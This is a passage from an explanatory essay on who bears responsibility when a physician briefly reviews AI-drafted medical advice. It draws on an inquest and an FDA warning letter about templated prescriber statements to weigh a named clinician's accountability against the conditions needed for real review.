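A reviewer can be responsible for an error they had little chance of catching. In the example, the developer decided what the note would contain, and the clinic decided how long the physician could spend on it. The physician controlled only the two-minute review at the end. But the physician's name is on the message, and the developer and clinic can cite that to argue that the physician is responsible.

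This arrangement is unfair to the physician and may make patients less safe. Correcting a fault in the developer's notes protects every later patient, not just the one whose reviewer spots it, but the developer has less reason to look for the fault if the reviewer is liable for mistakes. A reviewer who fears being sued may also send far more people to hospital than necessary, since a needless trip seldom leads to a lawsuit.

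The inquest into Hannah Royle's death illustrates how blaming the last person involved can leave other causes unaddressed. Replacing the clinical adviser would not have fixed the software's questions or the way the call handlers completed them.

One argument for having a named clinician is that patients have clearer recourse if they are harmed. They can complain to a licensing board and sue someone whose professional duties are well established, whereas a patient harmed by a chatbot faces a company whose terms say its product isn't for diagnosis or treatment. Clinicians who could lose their licence also have a reason to refuse an unsafe workload, and an employer who can't legally run the service without them is more likely to listen.

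Regulators can also question whether a signature reflects the signer's own judgement. The October issue of Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a case that did not involve AI. Pharmacies in the United States may make a modified copy of an approved drug if the prescriber records why the patient needs the change. In September, the FDA warned one pharmacy that its prescribers' reasons were word-for-word the same, as if chosen from a menu, and that the large number of orders suggested the reasons were a pretext. The agency objected to technology platforms that offer prescribers ready-made statements, because these cast doubt on whether anyone had exercised individual judgement.

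An investigator could examine clinicians' review of AI advice in much the same way. Records showing that a physician approved 300 drafts in a shift, changed none and never opened a transcript would be strong evidence that the review was nominal. They would also show whether the clinic knew about it. But the FDA's letter was a warning to a pharmacy about the rules on copying drugs, so it doesn't establish that a regulator would treat a hurried approval of triage advice as no approval.

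The two arguments are partly compatible. A named clinician gives the patient someone to hold to account after an injury, while the objection is mostly about whether that clinician could have prevented the injury. It is reasonable to hold reviewers responsible if they have enough time, can read the full conversation, can contact the patient and can reject a draft without penalty. The physicians who tested g-AMIE had the transcript but not the direct contact with patients that they wanted. A clinic that does not give its reviewers these conditions should bear more of the responsibility for the errors they miss.
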